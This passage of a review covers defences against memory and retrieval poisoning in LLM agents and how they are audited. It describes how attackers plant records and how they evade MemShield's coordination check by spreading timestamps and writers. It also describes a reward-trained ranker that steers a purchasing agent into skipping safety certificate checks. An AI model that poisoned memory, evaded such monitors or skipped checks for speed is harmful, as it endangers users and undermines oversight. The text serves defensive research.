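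CAPTURE was no more secure than the source filter against an attacker who had CAPTURE's released weights and tried 32 rewordings of each claim. Poisoning succeeded 24.7% of the time against CAPTURE and 22.1% against the filter, a difference small enough to be chance, though CAPTURE still followed more real changes. Attacks by 12 outside testers who hadn't seen the researchers' templates succeeded 18.3% of the time. CAPTURE adds about 0.6 seconds per turn, and a simpler model trained on the same labels achieved much of the improvement.

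These tests concern users' preferences, which are only one influence on an agent's priorities. CAPTURE handles safety separately, by setting a limit on risky replies that nothing in memory can change. Without this limit, attacks on safety succeeded about three times as often. Ordinary software could similarly block any order the purchasing agent places without a valid certificate. The agent could then learn that a manager now prefers cheaper suppliers, but it still couldn't skip the certificate check.

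### Balancing what the agent reads

At retrieval, a defence can assess records as a set rather than one by one. Yang and colleagues also combined their balanced rule (two documents for, two against and one neutral) with a warning about slanted evidence and tested this on four models from other companies. Answers moved back towards neutral in all eight combinations of model and direction of slant, and the reduction in slant was clear in seven.

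The rule also seemed to improve ordinary answers. When no documents had been added, GPT-5.4 rated the coverage of arguments at 4.5 out of 5 with the defence and 4.0 without it, while ratings for accuracy hardly changed. A small model sorts 20 documents by viewpoint in about 0.09 seconds on a graphics processor and one second on an ordinary processor. In one collection, however, it mislabelled at least one of the five chosen documents for 30.5% of questions.

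Retrieving equal numbers of records from each side can also mislead an agent. In the earlier example, three records favoured an unchecked order and seven opposed it, so the full store gave a probability of safety of 0.06. With two records from each side, the probability would be 0.50, just enough for the agent to order. Selecting records roughly in proportion to the store, such as one favourable and four unfavourable, would give 0.11, and the agent would refuse. But a proportional rule would also favour an attacker who filled the store with planted records. The best quota therefore depends on whether the company trusts its store more than its ranker.

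### MemShield: signs of a coordinated attack

Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, look for planted records that arrived together. Their defence checks the four records retrieved for a request in two steps. The first doesn't read the records' text. It uses each record's writer, time and context label (such as the session it came from) to calculate three numbers:

- the share of pairs written close together in time
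- 1 minus the number of different writers divided by the number of records
- the largest share of records with the same context label

In one example, someone asks whether a vegan could eat a Reuben sandwich. Three of the four records are planted and come from one writer and one session within four seconds. The fourth is a genuine definition from another source. Three of the six pairs of records are close in time (0.50), the four records have two writers (0.50), and three of the four share a label (0.75). A formula fitted to earlier cases combines these numbers into a score of 0.91, which is above the threshold of 0.78, so MemShield flags the set.

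If the score is below the threshold, a language model estimates the probability that each record is malicious. MemShield takes the highest of the four probabilities and compares it with a second threshold, which it sets using N sets known to be clean. If new clean sets resemble those, the judge's expected rate of false alarms is at most

α + 1/(N + 1)

With α = 0.05 and N = 30, the limit is about 8.2%. This step, called calibration, matters because models differ greatly in how readily they classify something as malicious.

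The judge alone caught only 38% of poisoned sets on average, and none with Mistral-7B. The complete system caught 99%, but so did the metadata check alone. Deshmukh and Das state in their abstract that the system stays within the 8.2% limit on false alarms, but the reported rate averaged 9.6%. The formula covers only the judge, and the metadata check adds more false alarms.

Attackers can avoid the patterns that the metadata check detects. MemShield caught 87% of planted sets when attackers spread out the timestamps, 73% when they used different writers, and 47% when they disguised all three signs. Because it relies on signs of coordination between records, it isn't designed to catch a single planted one, as in the attacks of Pulipaka and colleagues, where one saved memory was enough.

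The method may also suit a shared store better than one agent's private memory. If the purchasing agent saved four honest notes during one job, they would have the same writer, the same label and similar times, so they would score higher on all three measures than the planted set about the sandwich.

### DriftGuard: which memory changed the action

The memory that causes harm may not be the one that looks most suspicious. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a flight-booking agent that retrieved five memories. One was harmless but scored high on several common warning signs. Another looked ordinary but supplied an attacker's payment address. The leak of the user's details stopped only when the researchers neutralised the ordinary-looking one.

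DriftGuard learns from such experiments, which the researchers run before deployment. They restore an agent to the moment before an action and run it twice, once with the original memories and once with one of them neutralised. A language model neutralises the memory by removing harmful directions and keeping the useful facts. The researchers then record whether neutralising the memory changed the next action, stopped an attack, prevented a policy breach or allowed the task to succeed. They do this three times for each memory and take the majority result.

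They use these results to train a smaller model that predicts the probability of each of the four effects before the agent acts, so DriftGuard doesn't need to run the task again each time. Rerunning the task was about 20 times slower in the researchers' tests. During use, DriftGuard rewrites a memory if the highest of its four predicted probabilities passes a threshold.

With false alarms allowed on 10% of harmless memories, DriftGuard found 48% to 73% of the harmful ones, depending on the test and the agent. The best general-purpose model tested, Claude Opus 5 with examples, found 33% to 56%. Most of DriftGuard's alarms were still false because harmful memories were rare. In one test, about 4% of memories were harmful, so out of 1,000 memories, DriftGuard would have flagged about 23 harmful ones and 96 harmless ones.

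Rewriting a memory does less damage than deleting it, which may explain why the full DriftGuard defence worked better than expected from these figures. Across three attacks and three sets of tasks, it cut the attacks' success rate from 20–77% to 3–6%, and the agents completed more of their proper tasks. It added 1.5 seconds per task, mostly for rewriting. But when the threshold was close to zero, it rewrote almost everything and task success collapsed.

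None of the three established attacks had been adapted to evade DriftGuard, so these results can't be compared directly with CAPTURE's or MemShield's results against adaptive attackers. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting might not be safe against unfamiliar attacks, and that testing one memory at a time misses the combined effects of several memories.

### False alarms when nobody is attacking

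Most of an agent's records are harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms. If one in 1,000 retrieved sets contained a coordinated attack, a company with MemShield's average detection and false-alarm rates would get about 96 false alarms for every attack it caught.

Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured the side effects of simpler defences on ordinary conversations with no planted text. One defence showed each retrieved memory to a language model on its own and asked whether to trust or drop it. The model dropped 2.2% of the memories it judged, but 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory. A blind review of 50 dropped memories found good reason in the text to drop only two. A similar check on messages before the agent saved them blocked 0.4% of those messages.

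Neither defence caused a detectable loss of accuracy. The one that dropped memories changed accuracy by an estimated +0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.6 to +3.8). Running all the tested defences together used 4.5% more tokens. The dropped memories seldom mattered for these questions about past conversations, but they could matter more for the purchasing agent, where one safety record may decide an order.

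### Three kinds of failure

The defences can be compared on three cases involving the purchasing agent. In the first, an outsider plants a false record about a supplier's safety. In the second, the agent receives only the favourable records from a true but mixed history. In the third, a ranker trained to reward same-day orders keeps selecting true accounts of skipped checks.

| Defence | Planted false record | True but one-sided selection | Ranker with a flawed objective |
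|---|---|---|---|
| Content screening | Finds commands, misses plain falsehoods | No | No |
| Source labels | Helps if the labels are right | No | No |
| CAPTURE | Helps with false claims about the user | No | No |
| MemShield | Finds groups of planted records | No | No |
| Balanced selection | Limits the effect | Helps if the store has opposing records | May help if it runs after the ranker |
| DriftGuard | Helps | Can't see missing records | Might notice a harmful record |
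| Fixed principle | May help | May help | May help |

Content screening, source labels, CAPTURE and MemShield address only the case of a planted record, or something close to it. In the other two cases, the records are true, come from trusted sources and may have been in the store for months, so these defences have no basis for removing them. CAPTURE tests whether removing a record changes the reply, and gradually lowers the ranking of records whose removal never changes it. But this test doesn't show whether a record's influence is good.

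Balanced selection is the only one of these defences with direct evidence that it works against true but slanted material. It might also limit the effect of a badly trained ranker, if the software can tell records that favour checking from those that favour speed. DriftGuard might catch an account of a skipped check because it learns to predict breaches of policy, but it was trained on poisoned memories. None of these studies tested a defence against a ranker with a flawed objective.

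*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) more directly addresses memory systems trained on rewards. It proposes that a separate component check new material for consistency, age and access rights before an agent merges it into memory. The design is conceptual and has no measured results. A true account of a shortcut that was praised could pass all these checks, so the company would still need to test what the ranker does with it.

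### Replaying a decision

A replay audit can cover all three cases, although it works after the event. Suppose the purchasing agent ordered a valve without checking the certificate. The auditor restores the model, the store and the tools to their state just before the order, and replaces the real ordering system with a simulated one. The agent then makes the decision again under different conditions:

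- with the same five records in the same order
- with one record or several records removed
- with the five records in a different order
- with a record replaced by a neutral one of similar length
- with a record replaced by one that the ranker left out

The unchanged runs show how much the agent's behaviour varies by chance, which can be a lot. In Bhowmik's tests, the score on one conversation differed by nine points between the runs with and without one defence, even though that defence never took any action.

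An auditor who only removes records can miss a slanted selection. Suppose the agent read the three favourable records from the earlier example, which gave odds of 8 to 1 that the order was safe. Removing one lowers the odds to 4 to 1, and removing all three makes them even. The agent places the order at a probability of 0.5 or more, so it would order every time, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the selection didn't matter. With the three favourable records kept, the auditor would have to add at least four of the seven missing unfavourable records to change the decision.

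Testing every possible selection quickly becomes expensive. Even if the auditor considers only 20 records and the agent has five slots, the number of sets is

20! / (5! · 15!) = 15,504

Each set can appear in 120 different orders, which makes 1,860,480 contexts. The table assumes that each run costs five cents.

| Test | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 385 random sets, once each | 385 | $19 |
| 3,000 random sets, once each | 3,000 | $150 |
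| Every set, once | 15,504 | $775 |
| Every set, ten times | 155,040 | $7,752 |
| Every set in every order, once | 1,860,480 | $93,024 |

The auditor could test a random sample of 385 sets to estimate how often the agent skips the check, to within about five percentage points. Each record would appear in about 96 of those sets, so the auditor could also compare decisions made with and without it, but only to within about 12 points. The sample would also probably miss a rare but dangerous combination. If one set in 1,000 made the agent skip the check every time, there would be about a 68% chance that 385 runs included no such set, and a 5% chance that 3,000 runs included none.

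The auditor can improve on random sampling by starting with the five records that the agent read. Removing each one takes five tests, replacing each with a neutral record takes five more, and swapping each one with every one of the 15 omitted records takes 75. Some of these 85 tests will seem to show an effect by chance, so the auditor should rerun any that appear to show one. Larger changes, such as adding several unfavourable records at once, need separate tests.

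The auditor needs more than one decision to tell whether a ranker has learned a harmful bias. They could run each of 200 past requests five times with the trained ranker and five times with a plain similarity search. At the same price, these 2,000 runs would cost $100. If the agent skipped 30% of the checks with the trained ranker and 12% with the similarity search, the ranker would be steering it towards shortcuts, even if every record were true.

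The company has to prepare for such an audit before anything goes wrong. It needs to log which records the ranker chose from, which it selected and in what order, and to keep the original records, not just summaries of them.
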